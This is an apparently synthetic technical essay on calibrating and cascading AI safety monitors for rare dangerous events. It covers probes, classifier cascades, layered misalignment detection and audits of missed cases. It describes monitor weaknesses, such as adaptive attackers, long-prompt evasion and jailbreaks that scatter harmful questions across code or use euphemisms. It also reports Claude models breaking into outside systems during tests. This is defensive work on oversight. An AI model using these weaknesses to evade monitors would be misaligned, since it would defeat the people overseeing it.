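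*UniGuard* (2026) tests whether a confidence threshold still sends the intended share of cases for review on new kinds of data. The guard model decides a case itself if its confidence is high enough and otherwise passes it to a person or a stronger model. The threshold was meant to let it decide 80% of cases. On three unfamiliar benchmarks, a version without calibration training decided only 34% to 42%, so the share passed on roughly tripled. A version trained with an extra penalty for miscalibration decided 73% to 78%. Calibration during training can therefore make a threshold more reliable on new data, but this threshold was meant to pass on a fifth of cases, and one for rare events would be far stricter.

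*ProbGuard* (2026) uses the token probabilities at the start of a model's answer to estimate the risk that the answer will be unsafe, and its calibration improves with more of these probabilities. Its reference values come from sampling 128 answers to each prompt, so the smallest risk above zero they can show is 0.8%, about 80 times a base rate of 1 in 10,000.

### Telling the model the base rate

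A company could also try putting the base rate in the monitor's prompt, since language models often handle base rates badly without help. *Dual Traits in Probabilistic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) recommends this because models often fail to recall base rates. *CogBias* (2026) cites earlier work in which GPT-4 neglected base rates about as often as people do. *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses* (2023) compared a language model's estimates of a patient's chance of breast cancer before testing with doctors' estimates. The correct figure was 0.2% to 0.3%, and the model was off by 1.2 percentage points on average, compared with 8.3 for the doctors.

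Models react to a stated rate, but not by the right amount. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) told models how biased a coin was and read the token probabilities of heads and tails. Models without instruction tuning generally gave heads a probability of 60% to 80%, whatever the stated bias. Instruction-tuned models followed the stated bias more closely, especially when the coin always landed the same way.

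Laubrock ran the experiment closest to a monitor's task. Six base models and their post-trained versions judged whether texts were AI-written, given a stated base rate of either 20% or 80%. Moving from 20% to 80% multiplies the prior odds by 16, so a model that used the base rate correctly would shift its log odds by 2.8. The base models shifted by less, and most of the post-trained models shifted by more. Companies normally use post-trained models as monitors, so they should expect them to overreact to a stated base rate, at least at these moderate rates. None of these experiments used a base rate near 1 in 10,000.

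Stating the base rate as a count, such as "1 in 10,000 tasks", may help, because *CogBias* reports that language models, like people, neglect base rates less when they are given as counts than as percentages.

Putting the base rate in the prompt would do little for a monitor even if the model adjusted to it perfectly. The adjustment would subtract the same amount from every task's log odds, which leaves the ranking unchanged. If the model states whole percentages, rounding would make the ranking worse. A task that should score 95% in a balanced set should now score 0.19%, and the model would write 0% for it and for nearly every other task. The company would also count the base rate twice if it put the rate in the prompt and then applied the usual correction to scores calibrated without it. It is safer to leave the base rate out of the prompt, recalibrate the scores on labelled cases and then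 apply the correction. The company can then change the assumed rate without running the monitor again.

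## Combining cheap and expensive monitors in stages

Recalibration can't raise a monitor's likelihood ratio. Raising it requires more evidence about each case, and the obvious source is a second, stronger monitor. But strong monitors are expensive. Kramár and colleagues point out that having a comparably capable language model read every interaction could double a company's costs.

A cascade avoids most of that expense. A cheap monitor screens every case and escalates the suspicious ones to a more expensive monitor, which decides whether to raise an alert.

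### The arithmetic of two stages

Suppose a company handles ten million exchanges, each consisting of a user's request and the model's answer, and 1,000 of them are dangerous. Stage one flags 98% of the dangerous exchanges and 5% of the harmless ones. Stage two checks only the flagged exchanges and keeps 95% of the dangerous ones and 0.2% of the harmless ones.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Share dangerous |
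|---|---|---|---|
| All exchanges | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 0.01% |
| Escalated by stage one | 980 | 499,950 | 0.2% |
| Flagged by stage two | 931 | 1,000 | 48% |

Used alone, stage one would overwhelm reviewers with half a million false alerts. In a cascade, a false alarm at stage one only triggers a second reading. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic make this argument in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes a newer version of the company's misuse filters. The first stage can therefore use a low threshold and a small, fairly weak model. The base rate at stage two is then about 1 in 500 instead of 1 in 10,000.

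Write $r_1$ and $f_1$ for the recall and false-positive rate of stage one, and $r_{2|1}$ and $f_{2|1}$ for those of stage two among the cases that reach it. The cascade flags a case only if both stages do, so its totals are

$$R = r_1 \times r_{2|1} \qquad\qquad F = f_1 \times f_{2|1}$$

Here the recall is $0.98 \times 0.95$, or 93.1%, and the false-positive rate is $0.05 \times 0.002$, or 0.01%. The likelihood ratios also multiply, so 19.6 from stage one and 475 from stage two give 9,310. With prior odds of 1 to 9,999, that gives the precision of 48%. A third stage would add another factor to each product.

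The cost per case is

$$C = c_1 + e\,c_2$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the costs of running each stage once and $e$ is the share of cases escalated. When dangerous cases are rare, $e$ is almost the same as stage one's false-positive rate. If stage one costs a thousandth as much as stage two, this cascade costs 5.1% as much as running stage two on everything.

### False alarms that both monitors share

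The product formulas are exact only if the company measures stage two on the cases that reach it. Those cases are harder to classify than ordinary traffic. For example, an authorised security test looks like an attack to almost any monitor. Stage two is therefore more likely to wrongly flag a harmless case that stage one flagged than an average harmless case.

Suppose tests on ordinary traffic gave stage two a false-positive rate, $f_2$, of 0.1%. Its rate on escalated cases is

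$$f_{2|1} = \frac{P(\text{both stages flag} \mid \text{harmless})}{f_1} \leq \frac{f_2}{f_1}$$

If the two monitors make unrelated errors, stage one escalates only 5% of the cases that stage two would wrongly flag, and $f_{2|1}$ is also 0.1%. If stage one escalates all of them, the rate is $0.1\%/5\%$, or 2%. The same pair of monitors, each with the same separate test results, could therefore produce any of these outcomes:

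| Share of stage two's false alarms that stage one also raises | False-positive rate of stage two on escalated cases | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (unrelated errors) | 0.1% | 500 | 65% |
| 10% | 0.2% | 1,000 | 48% |
| 50% | 1% | 5,000 | 16% |
| 100% | 2% | 10,000 | 8.5% |

In the last row, the cascade raises the same number of false alerts as stage two would if it read everything, so stage one saves computation but doesn't improve precision. This is the worst case for false alerts, because a cascade can't flag a harmless exchange that stage two would have let through. A cautious company can therefore set stage two's threshold as if it worked alone, without counting on stage one to reduce false alerts.

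To get the full benefit, a company has to calibrate stage two on escalated traffic. Suppose stage one flags 5% of harmless cases and the company wants to certify that the two-stage system flags at most 0.01%. Stage two can then flag at most 0.2% of the harmless cases it receives. Certifying that limit at 95% confidence with the rank method takes 1,497 escalated harmless cases. Collecting them takes about 30,000 ordinary harmless cases, as many as a single monitor would need, but the expensive model has to read only one in twenty.

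A cascade catches more dangerous cases when its stages miss the same ones. If each stage catches 90% of dangerous cases and their misses are unrelated, the cascade catches 81%. If both stages miss the same cases, it catches 90%, because the second stage misses only cases the first has already missed. Ideally, the two monitors would raise different false alarms but miss the same cases. In practice, two monitors trained on similar data probably share both false alarms and misses.

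### What the first stage has to catch

Later stages check only what the first stage flags, so the whole cascade's recall can't exceed the first stage's. Test results at a 5% false-positive rate are about right for choosing a first stage, though they are nearly useless for choosing a final threshold. METR's best monitors caught 78% of sandbagging at that rate, so a cascade that began with one of them at that threshold could catch at most 78%.

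The first stage can miss very few events if it tests for something the event requires, instead of for suspicion. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes such a search. Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests because a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. They had been told they were in a simulation. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for more such cases. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude then read the flagged transcripts. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

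A model that never reached the internet can't have broken into an outside system, so this first stage should miss an incident only if the transcript doesn't show the connection. The four rediscovered incidents are weak evidence about recall, because finding all four is compatible with a true recall of 47%, and Anthropic already knew what these incidents looked like when it ran the search.

Anthropic's first scan also shows that choosing which records to search is itself a stage. It covered about 141,000 transcripts in which the company believed Claude could have had internet access, and it found three incidents. The fourth was in transcripts that the selection had missed, so a better reviewer would not have found it.

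The first stage can also be a topic filter. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse begin with a fast classifier that checks only whether the content is about biology. An attacker may find it harder to hide the subject than the intent. But the filter also sends every harmless biology question to the second stage, so that stage's false-positive rate on general conversation is a poor predictor of how it will perform on the content it receives. Anthropic's first stage looks for jailbreak attempts instead.

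Costs can help set stage one's threshold. Suppose each run of stage two costs 2 cents, a review costs $50 and a miss costs $50,000, as before. In the example of ten million exchanges, lowering stage one's threshold might raise the share of exchanges escalated from 5% to 10% and stage one's recall from 98% to 99%. The extra runs of stage two cost about $10,000. If stage two flags 0.2% of the additional harmless exchanges, reviewing them costs another $50,000. The cascade also catches nine or ten more dangerous exchanges, which avoids about $475,000 in costs from misses. If the reviewers have no spare capacity, the company would have to raise stage two's threshold to keep the number of reviews the same, which could cancel the gain.

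### Probes as a first stage

The first stage runs on every exchange, so it can make up most of the total cost. Anthropic's earlier cascade used two language models. The first was about a third as expensive as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. By the cost formula, stage one accounts for $0.333/(0.333+0.1)$ of the total, or 77%, which matches the share that Cunningham and colleagues report. Even if the first model had escalated nothing, the cascade would have cost about a third as much as running the second model on every exchange.

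An activation probe adds almost no computation, because it reads activations that the watched model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues compare a probe with a separate classifier, using Google's open Gemma models. The probe, which reads all layers of the 27-billion-parameter model, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while the 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion, or about 21,000 times as many.

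A probe that reads an answer as the model writes it has many chances to raise a false alarm, since one high reading is enough to escalate the exchange. Anthropic made two changes to the training to deal with this. The probe's score at each token is an average over the last 16 tokens, so a single odd word can't trigger it. (In use, a running average replaces the fixed window because it takes less memory.)

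The other change concerns labels. A training label covers a whole exchange, but a harmful exchange and a harmless one can begin with the same words. Ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% on that shared opening, although nothing in it is harmful yet. Anthropic therefore weights the error at each token $t$ by

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}}}$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score in log odds. Tokens that look harmless to the probe get almost no weight. In a harmful exchange, the probe has to become suspicious only where the harm appears. In a harmless one, a confident false alarm at any point dominates the error and gets a heavy penalty. Removing either change let more attacks through.

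With thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, the finished probe stopped nearly as many recorded jailbreaks as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, but it flagged harmless scientific requests more often. These false alarms would be a serious fault in a monitor that refuses requests on its own, but they are tolerable in a first stage.

The more worrying weakness is that a probe can miss attacks in unfamiliar inputs. Kramár and colleagues found that existing kinds of probe did badly on long prompts when trained on short ones. If a probe averages over the whole prompt, a short harmful passage in a long document barely changes the score. One of their remedies is to use the highest token score instead of the average. Training directly on long prompts also works, but it costs over ten times as much for similar results. Language models handle unfamiliar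 inputs better, which is a good reason to use one as stage two. However, the language model can't catch an attack that the probe has scored as harmless. Kramár and colleagues add that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor.

### Escalating only an uncertain band

The Gemini cascade uses two thresholds on the probe's score $s$:

$$\text{verdict} = \begin{cases} \text{harmless} & \text{if } s \leq \tau_1 \\ \text{the language model's verdict} & \text{if } \tau_1 < s < \tau_2 \\ \text{dangerous} & \text{if } s \geq \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

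The company relies on the probe alone when its score is very high or very low, and runs the more expensive monitor only when the score falls between two thresholds. Moving the thresholds further apart raises the cost because more cases go to the expensive monitor.

In tests on cyberattack prompts, a cascade of a probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error than Flash alone and cost about a fiftieth as much. Consulting Flash on 8% of prompts gave a lower error than either monitor alone, although the error bars were wide. The error measure is a weighted sum of false positives and misses, with the most weight on false positives from ordinary harmless prompts. This measure doesn't show how much recall the cascade would have if the false positive rate were limited to 0.02%.

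Whether escalation seems to help also depends on the baseline. The cascade can only add flags to those of a probe that flags everything above $\tau_2$, so neither recall nor the false-positive rate can fall, while it can only remove flags from those of a probe that flags everything above $\tau_1$, so neither can rise. A reported gain in recall may therefore be no more than lowering the probe's threshold would achieve. The fair test compares the cascade with a single monitor at the same false-positive rate.

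For very rare events, the upper threshold is hard to justify. Suppose that in the example of ten million exchanges, half the dangerous cases and 0.05% of the harmless ones score above $\tau_2$. The rest of the escalated cases go to stage two as before:

| | Runs of stage two | Dangerous cases flagged | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate everything above $\tau_1$ | 500,930 | 931 | 1,000 | 48% |
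| Flag above $\tau_2$ without a second opinion | 495,430 | 956 | 5,990 | 14% |

Skipping the second opinion for cases that score above $\tau_2$ saves 1% of the runs and multiplies false alerts by six. The saving is small because very few cases score that high, and false alerts rise because most of those cases are harmless. To keep false alerts within a limit of 0.02%, the company would have to set $\tau_2$ so high that fewer than 0.02% of harmless cases exceed it. The probe alone would then have to meet the standard set for the whole cascade.

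A company may still want to keep an upper threshold so that it can block something instantly, without waiting for a language model. The threshold also helps if an attacker has found wording that gets past the language model but not the probe, because a high probe score should then override the language model.

### Merging the two scores

In a plain cascade, stage two starts afresh. An exchange that barely crossed the first threshold and one with an extreme probe score get the same treatment, so the company throws away evidence it has already paid for. Anthropic's production system keeps it. A probe watches each exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and escalates it if the score crosses a threshold. A classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 then reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores as log odds:

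$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

If the probe gives 4 and the classifier gives −1, the combined score is 1.75. If the probe gives 0.5 and the classifier gives 3, it is 1.625. A high probe score can therefore outweigh a classifier score slightly on the harmless side, which could never happen if both scores had to cross their own thresholds.

Adding log odds has a basis in Bayes' rule. If two monitors report calibrated log likelihood ratios and their errors are unrelated, the combined evidence is the sum of the two. An equally weighted average ranks cases in the same order because it is half the sum. Cunningham and colleagues found that equal weights were close to the best for combining the probe and the Haiku classifier.

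They tested several pairs on about 7,000 exchanges from Anthropic's paid red-teamers, none of whose exchanges were in the training data. The probe and the Haiku classifier together stopped more attacks than two language-model classifiers together, although the second pair costs more to run. This is probably because the probe's ranking of the exchanges correlated less with the Haiku classifier's ranking than the second language model's did. All three were trained on the same kind of data, so reading internal activity instead of text seems to provide some separate evidence.

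This result has two limits. The researchers chose the weights on the same exchanges they used for the test, which somewhat inflates every pair's results. They also measured the correlation on attempted jailbreaks, but a cascade's precision depends on whether its monitors share false alarms on harmless traffic. Two monitors could easily disagree about attacks and still both flag the same harmless chemistry question.

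Anthropic ran the system on production traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 as a shadow deployment, a trial alongside the live service. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic. Based on the merged score, the system would have refused 0.05% of traffic, or roughly 1 in 110 of the escalated exchanges.

Nobody labelled all that traffic, but when dangerous exchanges are very rare, the refusal rate is nearly the false-positive rate. With a recall of 90% and a base rate of 1 in 100,000, correct refusals make up 0.0009 percentage points of the 0.05% refusal rate, which leaves a false-positive rate of 0.049%. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the false-positive rate would be 0.041%. If 1 exchange in 2,000 were dangerous, most refusals could be correct. Whatever the base rate, the false-positive rate can hardly exceed 0.05%.

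That ceiling is 2.5 times the 0.02% limit from the example of 200 reviews a day. The system refuses requests automatically, so it doesn't need to fit a human review budget, but a company that sent the same flags to human reviewers would have to review 500 of every million exchanges.

### How much the newer cascade improved

Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems. The oldest used one classifier for the prompt and another for the answer. Attackers got past it by scattering a harmful question across functions in a piece of code, or by telling the model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", so that neither the prompt nor the answer looked harmful alone. The later systems improved on it by reading the answer together with the prompt.

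| System | Computation relative to the oldest | Refusals of production traffic | Serious vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two language models in a cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then merged scores | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

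The two-model cascade used 5.4 times less computation than the single classifier. An updated, more efficient model accounts for a factor of three, and the cascade itself accounts for the remaining factor of about two. Replacing the first language model with a probe then reduced computation by another factor of eight.

Anthropic's headline comparison for refusals sets the final system against its original filters, which had a reported refusal rate of 0.38%. The other comparisons in the table are less favorable, since Anthropic's later version of the two-classifier system refused 0.073% and the final system refused slightly more than the two-model cascade did.

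The evidence on attacks is weaker. An attack counted as a serious vulnerability if it drew detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The final system had the lowest rate of serious vulnerabilities, but this is based on a single successful attack. If the system were no better than the oldest one, we would expect 3.7 successes in 198,000 attempts, and the chance of seeing one or none would be about 12%. Another reason for caution is that experts outside the paid programme, with considerable effort and automated tools, found an attack on the two-model cascade that worked for all eight questions, although nobody in the programme did.

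### Ranking by likelihood ratio under a cost limit

On a graph with one monitor's score on each axis, a plain cascade flags a rectangle in the top right corner, while a weighted sum of the scores flags everything beyond a sloping line. The best possible boundary may have neither shape. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a statistical result from the 1930s, the rule with the highest recall for a given limit on false positives flags cases in descending order of likelihood ratio until it reaches that limit.

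Flagging a combination of scores raises the false-positive rate by the share of all harmless cases that produce it, and raises recall by the share of all dangerous cases that produce it. The likelihood ratio is the second share divided by the first, so it measures the recall gained per unit of false-positive rate. Suppose another rule has the same false-positive rate as the likelihood-ratio rule. Switching to it means dropping some combinations and adding others that contain an equal share of harmless cases. Every dropped combination has a ratio at or above the cut-off and every added one has a ratio at or below it, so the switch can't increase recall.

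Invented figures for a probe and a language-model reviewer, each with only two possible scores, show how the rule works:

| Probe | Reviewer | Share of dangerous cases | Share of harmless cases | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 60% | 0.005% | 12,000 |
| Low | High | 15% | 0.05% | 300 |
| High | Low | 10% | 0.1% | 100 |
| Low | Low | 15% | 99.845% | 0.15 |

With a limit of 0.02%, the company flags every case in the top row, which uses 0.005%. The remaining 0.015% covers 30% of the harmless cases in the second row, so the company flags a random 30% of that row. Recall is 60% from the top row plus 4.5% from the second, or 64.5%. Using the remainder on the third row instead would give only 61.5%.

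The table also shows that the company needs the joint likelihood ratio, because the two monitors share false alarms and multiplying their separate ratios overstates the evidence. A high probe score on its own has a ratio of 667 (70% of dangerous cases against 0.105% of harmless ones), and a high reviewer score on its own has a ratio of 1,364. Their product is about 909,000, which is 76 times the true figure of 12,000. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a company that multiplied the ratios would report a 98.9% chance of danger when the real chance is 55%.

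The lemma assumes that both scores are already available, but the reviewer's score costs money, so the company has to decide when to pay for it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* notes that Hua and colleagues (2025) investigated how best to combine several monitors under a cost limit.

In the invented example, consulting the reviewer only when the probe is high would take about 0.1% as many reviewer runs as consulting it every time. The company could then not identify the cases in the second row, because the reviewer would never score them. Getting the extra 4.5 percentage points of recall means running the reviewer on everything, which costs about $200,000 for ten million exchanges at 2 cents each. If 1,000 of them are dangerous, the company catches 45 more, at about $4,400 each, which is well worth paying if a miss costs $50,000. If only ten are dangerous, it catches 0.45 more on average,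 at about $440,000 each. The case for a cascade therefore gets stronger as the event gets rarer. A probe with a finer score would let the company escalate only the upper part of the "low" group.

Estimating joint likelihood ratios takes many dangerous cases. If two monitors each have ten score levels, there are 100 combinations, and a company with a few dozen dangerous cases will have none for most of them. A weighted sum of the monitors' log odds needs only one relative weight and a threshold, so it is probably more practical, even though the Neyman-Pearson lemma implies that the true joint likelihood ratio could do better.

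### OpenAI's four layers

The same reasoning extends to longer chains of monitors. In October 2026, OpenAI described its internal system for detecting misaligned models. The system uses activation probes (layer 0), a model-based reviewer (layer 1), an investigative agent (layer 2) and an automated investigation (layer 3), followed by a human response. OpenAI says it is meant to let responders intervene before an incident escalates, which the March version often could not do.

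Suppose such a system watches ten million tasks, of which ten are dangerous. For half its final alerts to be real, the chain needs a total likelihood ratio of about a million. Four layers can reach that with a ratio of only 32 each, for example by each catching 95% of the dangerous tasks they receive and flagging about 3% of the harmless ones. With those invented rates, each layer would receive:

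| Layer | Harmless tasks received | Dangerous tasks received |
|---|---|---|
| Probes | 9,999,990 | 10 |
| Reviewer | 297,000 | 9.5 |
| Investigative agent | 8,800 | 9.0 |
| Automated investigation | 260 | 8.6 |
| People | 8 | 8.1 |

A $10 investigation would be far too expensive to run on every task, but running it only at the last automated layer costs less than $3,000 in total. Human reviewers then get a short queue in which half the tasks are dangerous, and that high proportion also makes the dangerous tasks easier to spot.

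Adding layers lowers recall. Four layers that each catch 95% of the dangerous events they receive catch 81% together. To keep overall recall at 90%, each would need to catch 97.4%. Two layers at 95% would keep it at 90%, but each would need a likelihood ratio of 1,000, which means a false-positive rate below 0.1%.

The assumption of a constant 3% also becomes less plausible at later stages. A harmless task reaches the investigative agent only after a probe and a reviewer have both wrongly flagged it, and an agent that only reread the same transcript would probably make many of the same mistakes. The agent can do better by gathering new evidence, for instance by opening the file that a suspicious command changed or checking whether a user had approved the action elsewhere. This ability is a stronger reason to use an investigative agent than its greater intelligence, because new evidence can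 settle cases that every reader of the transcript would get wrong.

OpenAI tests its system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and uses red-teaming. For a chain of monitors, tests on incidents and simulated attacks are most useful if every layer scores every case, including those that an earlier layer would have dropped, because the company can then tell which layers missed each attack. If the probes miss an attack that the reviewer would have caught, lowering the first threshold may be enough. If the reviewer would have missed it too, the extra escalations would cost money without catching it. For real traffic, the company needs to check a random sample of the unescalated cases, since only that can reveal attacks that nobody thought to simulate.

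## Checking for missed events and keeping the calibration current

A company learns its monitor's precision by using it, because reviewers read the alerts and record which ones were real. Recall is much harder to learn. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes the usual arrangement, in which people examine the activity that monitors flag. Nobody labels the dangerous tasks that score below the threshold, so the company's records don't show how many the monitor missed.

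Research on AI-written text has the same gap. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) measured how often detectors wrongly flagged applicants' essays, but it couldn't estimate how many AI-written essays they missed, because nobody knew which applicants had used AI. The paper cautions that its results may describe only the AI use that detectors can find. Likewise, any count of incidents based on a monitor's alerts may include only the kinds of incidents that the monitor can detect.

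### Sampling what the monitor let through

Developers can estimate how many dangerous events a monitor misses by checking a random sample of the cases it didn't flag. OpenAI sends the next layer of monitoring a random 5% of the activity that its probes don't flag. If that layer and human reviewers confirm two dangerous events in the sample, the probes missed about 40, since each event in a 5% sample represents about 20.

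Two events are a weak basis for an estimate. Counts of rare events in a random sample follow a Poisson distribution. A sample of this size would contain two or more events only 2.5% of the time if the average were 0.24, and two or fewer only 2.5% of the time if the average were 7.2. Dividing both averages by 5% gives a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 144 missed events. If the probes caught 100 events over the same period, their recall is about 71%, but it could be anywhere from 41% to 95%. With ten events in the sample, the interval would run from about half to just under twice the estimate.

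Sampling also takes a lot of work for each miss it finds. In the earlier cascade with ten million exchanges, stage one cleared 20 of the 1,000 dangerous exchanges and about 9.5 million harmless ones. Sampling 5% of these would nearly double the work of the expensive second model and pick up one of the 20 on average. People would also have to read about 450 false alerts from the second model to confirm that one miss.

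Even then, the estimate covers only the misses that the next layer detects. If it detects half of them, two confirmed events imply 80 misses, not 40. An attack that gets past both layers is never counted. A company can partly guard against this by giving a small random share of cases its most thorough investigation, regardless of their monitor scores.

### What a clean sample proves

The sample will often contain no dangerous events. If $n$ random checks find none, the 95% upper bound on the rate of dangerous events among unflagged cases is about $3/n$ (the rule of three), or 3 in 10,000 after 10,000 checks. In the example of a million tasks a day, the base rate is 1 in 10,000, so this result can't rule out a monitor that misses every event. Such a monitor would produce a clean sample 37% of the time, and a monitor with 90% recall would produce one 90% of the time, so a clean sample has a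 likelihood ratio of only about 2.5 in favor of the monitor that works.

To show that recall is at least 90% at this base rate, the company has to establish that fewer than 1 in 100,000 unflagged tasks are dangerous, which means checking 300,000 of them and finding no dangerous ones. At five minutes each, that is 25,000 hours of reading. Even a monitor with 99% recall would fail this test about a quarter of the time, because the sample would include one of its few misses.

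### Sampling more heavily at higher scores

Dorman and colleagues also address the problem that ordinary sampling almost certainly finds no cases of a sufficiently rare event. They use importance sampling, which means sampling from a distribution in which the event is more common, then multiplying each result by the ratio of its original probability to its new one. They demonstrate this on a small model trained on children's stories, estimating how often it writes something very hard to read.

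A company can do this with unflagged tasks by checking more of those that scored just below the threshold. If the audit selects case $i$ with probability $h_i$, each dangerous event it finds counts as $1/h_i$ events:

$$\text{estimated misses} = \sum_{\text{events found}} \frac{1}{h_i}$$

Here is an invented example, with a million unflagged tasks, 40 of them dangerous, and enough staff and computing for 50,000 checks:

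| Score | Tasks | Dangerous | Share checked | Checks | Weight of each event found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 20,000 | 30 | 60% | 12,000 | 1.7 |
| Middle | 180,000 | 8 | 10% | 18,000 | 10 |
| Low | 800,000 | 2 | 2.5% | 20,000 | 40 |

This audit finds about 19 dangerous events on average, whereas checking a uniform 5% sample finds two. Both methods give estimates that are correct on average, but the audit's standard error is 13 events, compared with 28 for the uniform sample. Uniform sampling would need about 190,000 checks to match the audit's precision.

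The gain depends on the monitor giving its misses fairly high scores. If the monitor gave all 40 dangerous tasks low scores because they used a new kind of attack, the standard error would be 40, worse than with uniform sampling. The weighted audit would find none of them 36% of the time, compared with 13% for the uniform audit. Karne's indirect requests, most of which the monitors missed, show that this is a realistic risk. The audit should therefore keep checking a reasonable share of the lowest-scoring tasks, because no weighting could correct the estimate if it never checked them.

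The company can also choose cases using a signal other than the monitor's own score. OpenAI's LASER method, for example, uses simple classifiers and reasoning models to pick out conversations worth evaluating. This is a good way to find missed events, but the company can estimate how many there are only if it knows each conversation's chance of being selected.

### A second monitor as the yardstick

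Another option is to measure a monitor against a stronger one. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that has Claude assess the safety of each conversation right after responding. A short added instruction prompts Claude to state the kind of harm, if any, and a priority for human review. At a 1% false-positive rate, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones.

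These figures equal recall only if the stronger classifier is always right. Suppose 1,000 conversations are harmful and the classifier flags 800 of them. If self-assessment catches 78% of those 800 but only 20% of the 200 that the classifier missed, self-assessment's true recall is 66%. False alarms by the classifier could make 78% too low, because self-assessment may have correctly let some of those conversations through.

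The method has been more convincing as a way to find missed events. Since June 2026, it has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. An operator who studied only the alerts from those other methods might never have learned of this misuse.

### Correcting for an imperfect judge

Nobody can read 300,000 transcripts, so a language model has to judge most of the sample, and it makes mistakes too. The usual correction is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 and long used to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) applies it to language-model judges. The formula is the same one used to convert a monitor's flagged share into a base rate, $(p-f)/(r-f)$, where $p$ is now the share of cases the judge flags, $r$ is the judge's recall and $f$ is its false-positive rate.

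*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the formula becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because the denominator is close to zero. For a judge with 20% recall and a 10% false-positive rate, the formula multiplies every error in the numerator by ten.

The formula fails for rare events even when the judge is strong. Suppose the judge has 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and it reads 50,000 unflagged tasks, two of them dangerous. It will flag about 52 tasks, 50 of them harmless. Chance moves the number of false flags up or down by about seven, roughly four times the number of correct flags. Almost 40% of the time, the judge will flag fewer than 50 tasks, and the formula will give a negative number of dangerous tasks, even if the company knows both error rates exactly.

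The judge's error rates are usually not known exactly. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often different reviews of a scientific paper made similar points. Its automated judge wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs, a false-positive rate of 3.2%, and the study set the estimate to zero whenever the judge matched less than 3.2% of pairs. This rule is sensible for common events, but for an event with a base rate of 1 in 10,000, an estimate of zero would mean only that the judge is too inaccurate to measure it. Because the study tested only 94 dissimilar pairs, the judge's actual false-positive rate could also be anywhere from about 1% to 9%.

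The false-positive rate also has to be measured on the population being monitored. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) set its detectors' thresholds for 1% false positives on benchmark texts, then found higher rates on control pages from the part of the web it was studying, and used those rates instead. If some control pages contained AI-written text, the measured rate is too high and the estimated share of AI-written content is too low. Unnoticed dangerous tasks among the supposedly harmless ones used to test a judge would have the same effect.

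The correction can't estimate missed events when the judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a language model judge for customer-facing transaction agents that flagged no problems in one batch of conversations, although there were some. On other batches, the correction raised the estimated share of failures three to six times. That range is only a rough guide, because the correction needs recall and the flagged share to use the same unit, and here the judge's recall of about 20% was calculated over failure types and the flagged share over single conversation turns.

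*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends splitting the labelled cases between the two classes so that the confidence interval is as short as possible. For rare events, almost all the labelled cases should be harmless, because a tiny error in the false-positive rate can double the estimated event rate, while overestimating a 90% recall as 100% makes the estimate only 10% too low.

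Having people read every case the judge flags is usually better than applying the correction. In the example, they would read 52 transcripts instead of 50,000 and find about two dangerous tasks. The company then only has to divide the confirmed number by the judge's recall. That recall is still uncertain, and it is probably lower on these cases than on others because another monitor has already missed them.

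### Replayed incidents, planted tests and synthetic cases

Measuring the recall of either the monitor or the judge requires cases known to be dangerous. Recorded incidents are the most realistic. A company can replay them through every new version of its monitor, but it will have few, and only ones that somebody noticed. If a monitor catches all of 20 recorded incidents, its recall on similar ones is at least 86% with 95% confidence. That result is only weak evidence about its recall on incidents subtle enough to have escaped notice.

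Developers also tend to improve a monitor using the incidents it missed, and those incidents can then no longer be used to test it. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* excluded test sets that overlapped with a detector's training data when it estimated how much that detector missed. One family of detectors scored almost perfectly on text from the same source as its training data, but those scores didn't predict how it performed on text from other sources. A company should likewise keep some incidents away from the people who train the monitor.

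Planted tests are staged events that staff put into the live system without telling the reviewers. Unlike a replay, they test the whole process, including whether the system logs the activity, whether people recognise it and how fast they respond. With 100 planted events, the company can measure recall to within about six percentage points if the true figure is near 90%. But frequent planting makes dangerous cases more common in the reviewers' queue, which can make reviewers more alert than usual. The company also has to remove planted events from its incident counts.

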